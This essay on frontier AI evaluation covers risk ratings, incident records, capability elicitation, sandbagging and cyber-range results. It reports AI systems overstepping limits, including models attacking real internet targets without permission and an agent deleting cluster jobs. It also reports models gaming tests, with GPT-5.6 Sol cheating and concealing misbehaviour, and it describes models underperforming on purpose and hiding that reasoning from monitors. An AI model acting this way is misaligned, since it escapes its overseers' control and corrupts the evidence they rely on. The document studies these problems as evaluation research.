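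The disclosure also prompted Anthropic, a competitor, to review 141,006 past runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet from, or while working with, a test environment run by Irregular, the outside testing company. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the environment was misconfigured, and the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests.

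Anthropic reported the three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. They were already in Anthropic's records, but no scheduled test would have found them, because the tests measured whether the model completed its task, not whether it had left the test environment. This is an example of the European code's trigger for incidents in similar models, whether or not Anthropic had the code in mind.

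Another case followed within days. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of its test systems, and staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes. According to ai.rud.is, AISI had run one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and in ten of those runs a model had acted against real targets on the internet without permission. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

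AISI's ten runs in 122 come to about 8%, while Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs come to about 0.002%. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, removed their usual safeguards and repeated a single challenge. It pointed out that the public cannot use the models in this way. The gap shows how much an incident rate depends on the conditions, so there is reason for caution about any low rate.

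### Anthropic's August 2026 rating

In response to these incidents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 raised the company's risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". This category, which the *Risk Report* of February 2026 called "sabotage", covers the danger that AI systems with extensive access sabotage important work, for instance by corrupting safety research or the training of their successors. Anthropic published the August report on 14 August, and it covers the period to 15 July, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

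The older rating had seemed settled as recently as 25 June, when Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The correction changed the alignment risk given in the summary from "low" to "very low", to match a later section, but fifty days later the rating was "low".

Anthropic argues that the risk is low because its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, the misalignment it knows of would do little catastrophic harm, and severe misalignment across many situations would probably have come to light. It also argues that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage if a model did attempt something harmful.

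The new rating is precautionary. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed it to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. According to ai.rud.is, the company acknowledged in the report that its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating. The report also covers Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not give this as the reason for the change.

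In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the "low" rating but thought Anthropic's argument for it was odd. One part of the argument already rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the total risk can't be lower than that. He also doubted that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, since Anthropic had not noticed the three incidents until a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. This second objection is stronger because the incidents, though far from catastrophic, bear directly on whether Anthropic would notice a catastrophe developing.

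The rating rose 24 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which was partly luck. Anthropic learned of all these incidents after the report's coverage date and could have left them for the next report, up to six months later, but it included them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published an outside check, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October, 67 days after the report, and described it as relatively lightweight.

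### Why a lack of incidents is weak evidence

Before July, Anthropic's record in these tests looked clean. A clean record can mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that the system had too few chances to go wrong.

The less traffic a developer checks, the more incidents it is likely to miss. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitor examined only 0.2% of the traffic in which the incidents behind the new rating occurred. If the monitor samples transcripts at random and detects every incident in them, it has a 0.6% chance of catching at least one of three incidents. It would take about 1,500 incidents to give it a 95% chance of catching one, so an empty log from such a monitor is almost no evidence that incidents are rare.

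Sometimes there is no log to check. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the traffic of its human feedback contractors, roughly 50,000 people who held about 133 million exchanges with its models. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, the search flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. That search is better evidence than the earlier lack of flags, but it depends on which transcripts survived and how well the later filter works. According to an interpretation on ai.rud.is, the report retroactively worsens the rating for known chemical and biological weapons because of this gap.

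In another case, an agent working for an Anthropic employee deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. No one was monitoring the agent or the employee's other AI use. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone, and might not have noticed if the agent had copied something instead. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

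Even with perfect monitoring, developers can learn little about rare events from a small number of trials. If a developer sees no incidents in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a thousand clean runs, it could still be about three incidents per thousand. Anthropic eventually found a rate of one incident in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer that checked 10,000 runs would have had an 81% chance of finding no incidents.

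The problem is worst for the harms that ratings are meant to cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophic attack happens once a century on average and that AI triples the rate. The chance of a year without an attack falls only from 99% to 97%, so a quiet year is weak evidence that AI hasn't raised the rate. A quiet year could also mean that the safeguards worked or that no capable attacker has tried yet, and neither would show that the model lacks the ability.

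Members of the US Congress pressed Anthropic on the same point. In a follow-up letter, the office of Representative Greg Casar listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which models and time periods the 141,006 runs covered and whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

An absence of incidents is stronger evidence when a developer knows what share of them it would have caught. It can measure that share by staging incidents and counting how many its monitors detect. In a similar exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

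## Finding out what the system can do at its best

A failed test, like a clean incident record, is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Success is easier to interpret, because a model that has broken into a hardened browser clearly has the ability to do so. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do, so a test with a fixed token budget underestimates them by more. Because the error tends to grow from one model to the next, developers can't correct for it by adding the same amount to every score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tight budget lowers an older model's score by 5 points and its successor's by 20. If their real scores are 70 and 90, the tester sees 65 and 70. With a threshold of 80, the successor is really 10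 points above it, but the test shows a 5-point improvement and a score 10 points below the threshold.

### The steps of elicitation

Testers usually start by removing refusals, which means testing a helpful-only model. On three of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra for the Critical level in biology, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher than the ordinary version twice and lower once (0.35 against 0.40 on the protein-function test). The differences may be noise, or the extra training that removes refusals may have reduced the model's ability somewhat. On the protein-function test, OpenAI reported the higher of the two scores, which is a sensible rule when the aim is to find the model's best performance.

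The model also needs a good scaffold to perform at its best. For the trials against a hardened browser and operating system, OpenAI ran Astra in Codex, the programming scaffold it sells to customers, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. Testing with its own commercial scaffold shows a developer what a customer could do on the first day of access. An attacker may still build a scaffold better suited to the attack.

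The token budget has to increase with the length of the task. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and the failure alone doesn't show whether the model was stuck or had run out of tokens.

AISI raises the token budget in stages and watches the score. If the score is still rising at the last stage, it is only a lower bound on what the system can do. If it has levelled off, the budget was probably large enough, at least for that scaffold. One recent model's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. OpenAI now publishes similar curves. Its GPT-5.6 card shows how scores change with the amount of thinking the model does, instead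 of giving a single number.

Testers also let the model try each task several times, so they have to decide how to summarise the results. Astra solved nine of the ten challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine solved challenges are the better guide to the danger when an attacker can retry in private, while the average success rate is more useful when a single failure would expose the attacker.

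Finally, experts read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, to find failures caused by the test itself. For example, SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in browser software. OpenAI found that the test's public grading program could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, which limited how high any model could score. OpenAI added a second AI agent to check each run and reported the problem to the test's maintainers.

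However, transcripts are becoming less informative. AISI tested Astra on mathematics problems without letting it write out any reasoning, and measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. But if a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out, reviewers have less evidence of why it failed.

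Outside evaluators can carry out these steps only with the developer's help. METR (2026) received substantial help for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without refusals, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. AISI could assess Astra's raw reasoning, but it had limited time and did not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. In long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that the customer interface should have supplied were missing.

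### How to count a refusal

Testers who use the ordinary model have to decide how to score refusals. On the 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, that decision determines whether Astra reaches the threshold of 48 correct answers (80%). Its original score was 38 (63.33%). Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct added 16, for a total of 54 (90.00%).

Those are the two extremes, and other rules give results in between. The table assumes that the 16 questions received no credit in the original score.

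| Treatment of the 16 refused questions | Correct answers | Score | Reaches 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 38 of 60 | 63.3% | No |
| Random guesses among four options | 42 of 60 | 70.0% | No |
| Left out | 38 of 44 | 86.4% | Yes |
| All correct | 54 of 60 | 90.0% | Yes |

Astra would have needed to get ten of the 16 refused questions right to reach the threshold. It got 86% of the other questions right, so it would have passed comfortably if the refused ones were no harder. But Astra presumably refused the questions that looked most dangerous, and those may also be the hardest.

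The 90% is an upper bound because it treats every refusal as a correct answer. The bound applies only to that run, though, because a better scaffold or more thinking time might have corrected some of the six wrong answers.

An upper bound is most useful when it falls below the threshold. On the questions about published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36% before the adjustment and 45.37% after it, both below the 54% threshold, so refusals can't explain why it fell short. The counting rule didn't change the result on the other two tests either, because Astra exceeded each test's threshold both before and after the adjustment (48.44% and 63.46% on unpublished protocols, 55.78% and 63.11% on virology troubleshooting).

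SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, leaves refused questions out of the calculation. This in effect assumes that the model would do as well on them as on the others, so the result is a best guess, whereas OpenAI's rule gives a limit. Under SecureBio's rule, a pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, between OpenAI's two figures.

Refusal-adjusted scores are a poor way to track a model's progress because they rise whenever a developer trains the model to refuse more. A model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the jump in certain scores to safety training rather than better knowledge of biology. Anyone tracking only the adjusted scores would have seen an apparent rise in risk that came mostly from a safeguard. A helpful-only model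 avoids this problem because it attempts nearly every question.

### When the test itself misleads

A score can also be misleading because the test is saturated, meaning that models already score near the maximum. OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench for this reason, and may also retire the tacit-knowledge questions and the unpublished protocols. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94% on the simulated network attacks in Irregular's older set of short challenges. On FrontierCyber, a harder test with real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. A developer with only the network-attack results would have seen a gain of six points and missed that Astra solved about two and a half times as many of the harder challenges.

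AISI has the same difficulty with its own short hacking tasks. These would take a skilled person up to 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always completed the longest ones, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI therefore can't put a firm upper limit on either model's time horizon. Replacement tests can quickly become too easy as well. In the Astra card, OpenAI introduced SRE-Bench, which tests how well a model can analyse software without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges when given four tries at each.

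Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest level of thinking that OpenAI tried, but contamination (the presence of test material in a model's training data) may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one, which suggests that some of the score came from memory. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch.

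Memory probably doesn't account for the whole 61-point difference. The original test gives partial credit and combines the best results of five attempts, while OpenAI describes the results on the new version as a rate of complete exploits. The newer flaws may also be harder. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during the new test and used them in its attacks, so its ability was real. The 100% score overstated what Astra could do with an unfamiliar flaw, but dismissing the result because of contamination would have been a worse mistake.

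Hints can also leak into a test by accident. In the protein-binding test, the name of one setting contained the phrase "single_true", which gave away the number of right answers. OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts, since the scores alone did not show it.

The leak does not seem to have helped the finished model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% on this test, and Astra scored 0.0%, both with and without refusal training. A model picking one protein at random would be right about a fifth of the time, so Astra must have been answering in some other way, perhaps by naming several proteins or none. A score well below chance is a reason to read the answers before treating it as evidence of low ability.

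Contamination and leaked hints raise scores, so a score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model solved the tasks as intended. An inflated score may burden users with safeguards they don't need. Underestimating ability is usually more serious, because a developer may release a dangerous model without the protection it requires.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Besides the errors that come from the testers or the test, a model could cause one itself by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To sandbag only during tests, it would have to distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This ability doesn't imply sandbagging, since a model that recognises a test may try harder instead.

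Models seem increasingly aware of when they are being tested. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests, sometimes without writing that it had, and that people should assume later versions always know they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. This goes further than the evidence, but it is a reasonable working assumption for anyone relying on a low score.

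It is much less clear how often models sandbag on their own. In the main experiments, researchers instructed or trained models to underperform, so the results show whether a model can sandbag and whether anyone would notice, but not how often it happens in ordinary testing.

In one such experiment, OpenAI instructed two models to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A fall of that size could change a rating. On the tacit-knowledge test, it would take Astra's refusal-adjusted score from 90% to about 74%, below the threshold.

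OpenAI also checked whether a second AI system could detect the deception by reading the model's reasoning. When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately got wrong, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra did not hide its reasoning in this test when OpenAI only mentioned that a monitor was reading it, so the result tells us more about Astra's ability to hide its reasoning than its inclination to do so. OpenAI concluded that if the model did try to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". If Astra scores low, the absence of suspicious reasoning in its transcripts is therefore only weak evidence that the score reflects its true ability.

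In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest between two small teams of researchers. One team prepared five versions of an open-weight model. It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the team investigating them.

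The investigating team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activity inside the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored both sandbagging models to their full performance, but fine-tuning on examples from other tests did not. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some models that weren't hiding any ability, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

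That ambiguity matters less for a risk rating, because the developer needs to know what the model can do and can use the higher score whatever the reason for the gap. If an honest model improves after training on one worked example, the original test underestimated it, and a user could fine-tune it in the same way. If the score stays low after this kind of training, it is much more trustworthy than a low score from prompting alone.

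The method may not work as well on a frontier model. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to perform well only when given a password may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own, which might resist the training. They used only one base model and tests with clear right answers. The correct examples also came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. A developer testing its most capable model has no stronger one to supply examples, so human experts would have to write them. For some of the most dangerous tasks, nobody has a correct answer.

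GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents of this kind, and OpenAI shared them with METR. This gives METR some reassurance that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection instead of learning to behave. To tell which had happened, evaluators would need more access to a developer's internal systems than they traditionally get before a release.

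### One model, several results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that results can diverge widely even when one organisation runs one set of tests. METR used software tasks to try to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy, for instance to obtain hidden answers.

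| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure.

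Like a refusal, an attempt in which the model cheats doesn't show what it would have done if it had tried the task properly. Counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, and counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why that interval is so wide.

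METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress, to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR's independent measurement therefore contributed less to its conclusion than OpenAI's own data did. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

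Tests on AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack, show how the token budget affects results. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Two evaluators could therefore publish very different results for the same model if one used ten times as many tokens.

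Small samples add to the uncertainty. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a newer version in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it, so this result is better evidence of a real improvement.

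In November 2026, AISI used a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with these models. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

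| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. Its success rate is now saturated for the newest models and can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, though time and cost still can.

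AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes reasons they could overstate or understate what the models can do. A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. No security staff were watching, so the test doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection in a real company. The range is also smaller than most corporate networks, which leaves fewer ways in but less to search. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the contrast between none and all may exaggerate the difference between the models.

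The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold already inside. That should show how much of the success depended on the extra access.

Evaluators also got different results when they tested GPT-6 Astra against well-protected targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges, but OpenAI's experts watched it break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both findings can be correct because the targets differed, but differences in testing effort may also have mattered. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for more than a day before its first success. On Zero Energy, at least half of Astra's successful runs took 42.6 hours or more, and an evaluator who stopped every run after a day would have recorded those as failures.

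## Turning test results into a rating

After testing, a developer must turn results that rarely agree into one rating for each area. It can conclude that the model meets the threshold, that the model falls short, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

To show that a model meets a threshold, the developer needs the model to succeed at something close to the real task. Showing that it falls short requires failures on tests that a model meeting the threshold would have passed. Often the developer has neither kind of evidence and must decide how much doubt justifies a higher rating.

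### Astra in biology

GPT-6 Astra was above the indicative threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests for a High rating in biology and below it on all four tests for Critical. OpenAI gave the model a precautionary rating of High.

A majority vote among the tests would have given the same result, but OpenAI doesn't decide ratings that way. Later in September it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High even though their published scores were above the threshold on only two of the four High tests. Sol missed a third threshold by less than a point (79.2% against 80%), but Luna missed it by more than ten points. In practice, OpenAI seems to give a model a lower rating only when its results are weak enough to justify one, and to consider two failures out of four insufficient.

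The four High tests all concern laboratory knowledge, which OpenAI believes novices lack. If a model did badly on all four, OpenAI could argue that this lack of knowledge still protects the public. Good results on some of them undermine that argument, but nobody has yet shown that a novice with the model would succeed in the laboratory. OpenAI wrote that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", so the rating could come down.

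For the Critical rating, OpenAI focuses on the design of new pathogens, a skill it thinks an expert would need help with. It tests that skill with tasks that should be easier than designing a pathogen, so a model that fails them presumably can't design one. One task uses academic researchers' measurements of how well three newly found bat coronaviruses enter cells carrying a receptor from each of 35 mammals. The model has to predict and rank measurements it hasn't seen. Astra scored 0.42 and its helpful-only version 0.45, both below OpenAI's threshold of 0.75.

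The argument holds only if design is a necessary step and the tests are good proxies for it. OpenAI's work with outside experts identified four other obstacles at this level: coming up with ideas, laboratory work, operational help and laboratory automation. None of the four tests is aimed at these. If a model could help an expert get around the design problem, perhaps by running specialised biology software, low scores on these tests would be less reassuring.

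The distance between Astra's scores and the thresholds supports OpenAI's case. Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.43) on the coronavirus test, and the two models scored 0.528 and 0.529 on the test with shells of the AAV virus. Astra clearly improved only on the protein-function test, where it scored 0.40 to Sol's 0.30, closing a third of the gap to the threshold in one generation.

SecureBio's results are similarly mixed. Astra was level with Sol on one test of knowledge about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and behind it on another. But a helpful-only Astra was better at rebuilding published AI models of biology, reaching 83% of their original performance compared with Sol's 69%. It also gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, though expert reviewers doubted the method would be practical. Astra's gains over Sol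 were mostly in carrying out tasks rather than in knowledge, and the question-and-answer tests for High would miss most of those gains.

### Astra in cybersecurity

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways. The strongest evidence for Astra concerns the first, which requires the model to develop working zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention.

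In the trial that OpenAI's experts supervised, Astra broke into a hardened browser in 29 hours. At the experts' request, it then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer). In a separate trial, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

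The request to adapt the attack changed the target without suggesting a method, so the case for counting it as human intervention is weak, though a strict reader might still do so.

Astra succeeded in 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, in some cases by exploiting previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let anyone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Elite, the hardest tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

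The two sets of results are compatible because the targets differed and Astra had web access only in OpenAI's trials. The failures still limit what anyone can conclude about how many hardened systems Astra could break into, and simple statistics can quantify that limit.

If a model succeeds on a fraction p of targets of some kind, the chance that it fails on seven in a row is (1 − p)^7. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible:

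p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

After seven failures in seven tries, the true success rate could still be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence. (The 3/n shortcut for clean incident records would give 43%, which is too high because the shortcut is accurate only for larger numbers of tries.) An evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it to 1%.

Even the 35% holds only if the seven tries are independent and the seven challenges resemble the targets that matter. Running each challenge a hundred times would give stronger evidence that Astra can't solve those seven, but little evidence about whether it could solve a different one. If Irregular's Elite challenges are harder than most critical systems, Astra's success rate on real systems could be well above 35%. If all seven failures had the same cause, such as a time limit, they should count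 as closer to one try than seven.

By the same arithmetic, two successes in two tries are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, since 0.22 squared is about 0.05. A rate between 22% and 35% would therefore fit either result alone, but the two results together would still be surprising. If Astra had the same chance of success on all nine targets and succeeded on two, the chance that both successes would fall in OpenAI's pair is one in 36, or about 3%. The difference probably comes from the targets or the testing effort rather than luck.

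The weakest part of OpenAI's case is the claim that Astra can defeat "many" hardened systems. The browser and operating system results show that it can defeat some, and failures against other targets wouldn't change that. But OpenAI described its targets as "including" these two and didn't publish how many it tried, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Inferring "many" from two is reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended programs in wide use and because Irregular found new flaws in several other kinds of product. The evidence easily supports OpenAI's August position that it could not rule out Critical. Whether it supports the firmer September statement that Astra meets the threshold is less certain than the wording suggests.

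### How much doubt justifies a higher rating

A developer that can't tell which rating is correct will sometimes choose the wrong one, so its decision should depend on how bad the consequences of each kind of mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm (a higher rating that the model didn't need) and M the cost of a miss (a lower rating for a model that has crossed). Raising the rating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × M. Raising it is cheaper when

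p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Raise the rating when the probability of crossing exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times as high | 17% |
| 20 times as high | 4.8% |
| 100 times as high | 1.0% |

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should raise a model's rating once the chance that it has crossed the threshold reaches about 5%. Most of these precautionary ratings may then turn out to be wrong. Suppose the developer raises the rating of 100 models, each with a 6% chance of having crossed. About 94 of those ratings will be false alarms, but the other six will avoid misses that would have done as much harm as 120 false alarms. The policy is worth having even though any single rating is very likely wrong, so a later finding that one model was harmless doesn't prove that the developer decided badly.

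The rule also shows how mixed test results can lead to a single decision. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that a model is above the threshold for High at 30%, and that each test is passed by 80% of models above the threshold and 10% of those below it (all three numbers are invented). A pass multiplies the odds by 8 (80 divided by 10), and a failure multiplies them by about 0.22 (20 divided by 90). Astra passed three biology tests and failed one, but OpenAI suspects that two of the tests it passed no longer distinguish between strong models.

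| Passes that count as evidence | Probability that the model is above the threshold |
|---|---|
| All three | 98% |
| Only the virology test | 43% |
| None, leaving only the failed test | 9% |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should choose High in every row, even if it discards every test the model passed. The starting estimate affects the rating more. If the developer had started at 10% instead of 30%, the probability in the last row would be 2.4%, which would justify a lower rating. The table's figures also assume that the tests are independent, but the real tests overlap, so three passes are weaker evidence than the first row implies.

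Nobody has reliable figures for F and M, and the rule offers only two choices. A developer can often delay the release and run another test, which is worth doing if the test won't take long and its result could change the decision. The harm from a miss also depends on how the developer releases the model. The same 3% chance might be tolerable for a closed model but not for published weights, which nobody can recall.

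People who interpret "meaningful" assistance differently will also disagree about p, and more testing won't resolve that. The rule treats each decision separately, so it ignores the harm done by frequent false alarms. If every new model is rated High as a precaution, users and governments may stop reacting to the label.

A false alarm mostly harms the developer and its customers, while a miss mostly harms people who had no say. Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm overall as a false alarm, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss. For the developer, a miss is then only twice as bad as a false alarm, so it would wait to raise the rating until the probability of high risk reached 33%.

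### A laboratory trial of the biology ratings

The precautionary ratings of 2025 assumed that novices might gain practical skill from a chatbot's knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with a randomised trial at the nonprofit Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

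A random half (76 people) could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants weren't taught any methods and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used AAV. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

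Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

The secondary results lean slightly in favour of AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They fitted that model after seeing the main result, so it carries less weight than the planned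 comparison.

One reading is that the companies over-rated their models. The AI group had Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with ASL-3 protections weeks earlier, and for the last two weeks they had GPT-5, which OpenAI rated High. Even without safety classifiers, novices using these models did no better on the core tasks than the group without AI. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and the people who used AI came to think less of it over time.

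The result surprised specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions made beforehand by 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. The median prediction was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate.

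The trial also casts some doubt on the threat model. More than half of the people without AI managed the cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. OpenAI's tests for High assume that tacit knowledge is a main obstacle for novices, but it wasn't much of one for this task. Other tasks, such as DNA assembly and virus production, were much harder than expected.

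The other reading is that caution was right because the trial was too small to rule out a dangerous effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but few novices in either group succeeded. The trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (from 6.6% to about 12% of novices) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). The novices may also have used the models badly, since 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

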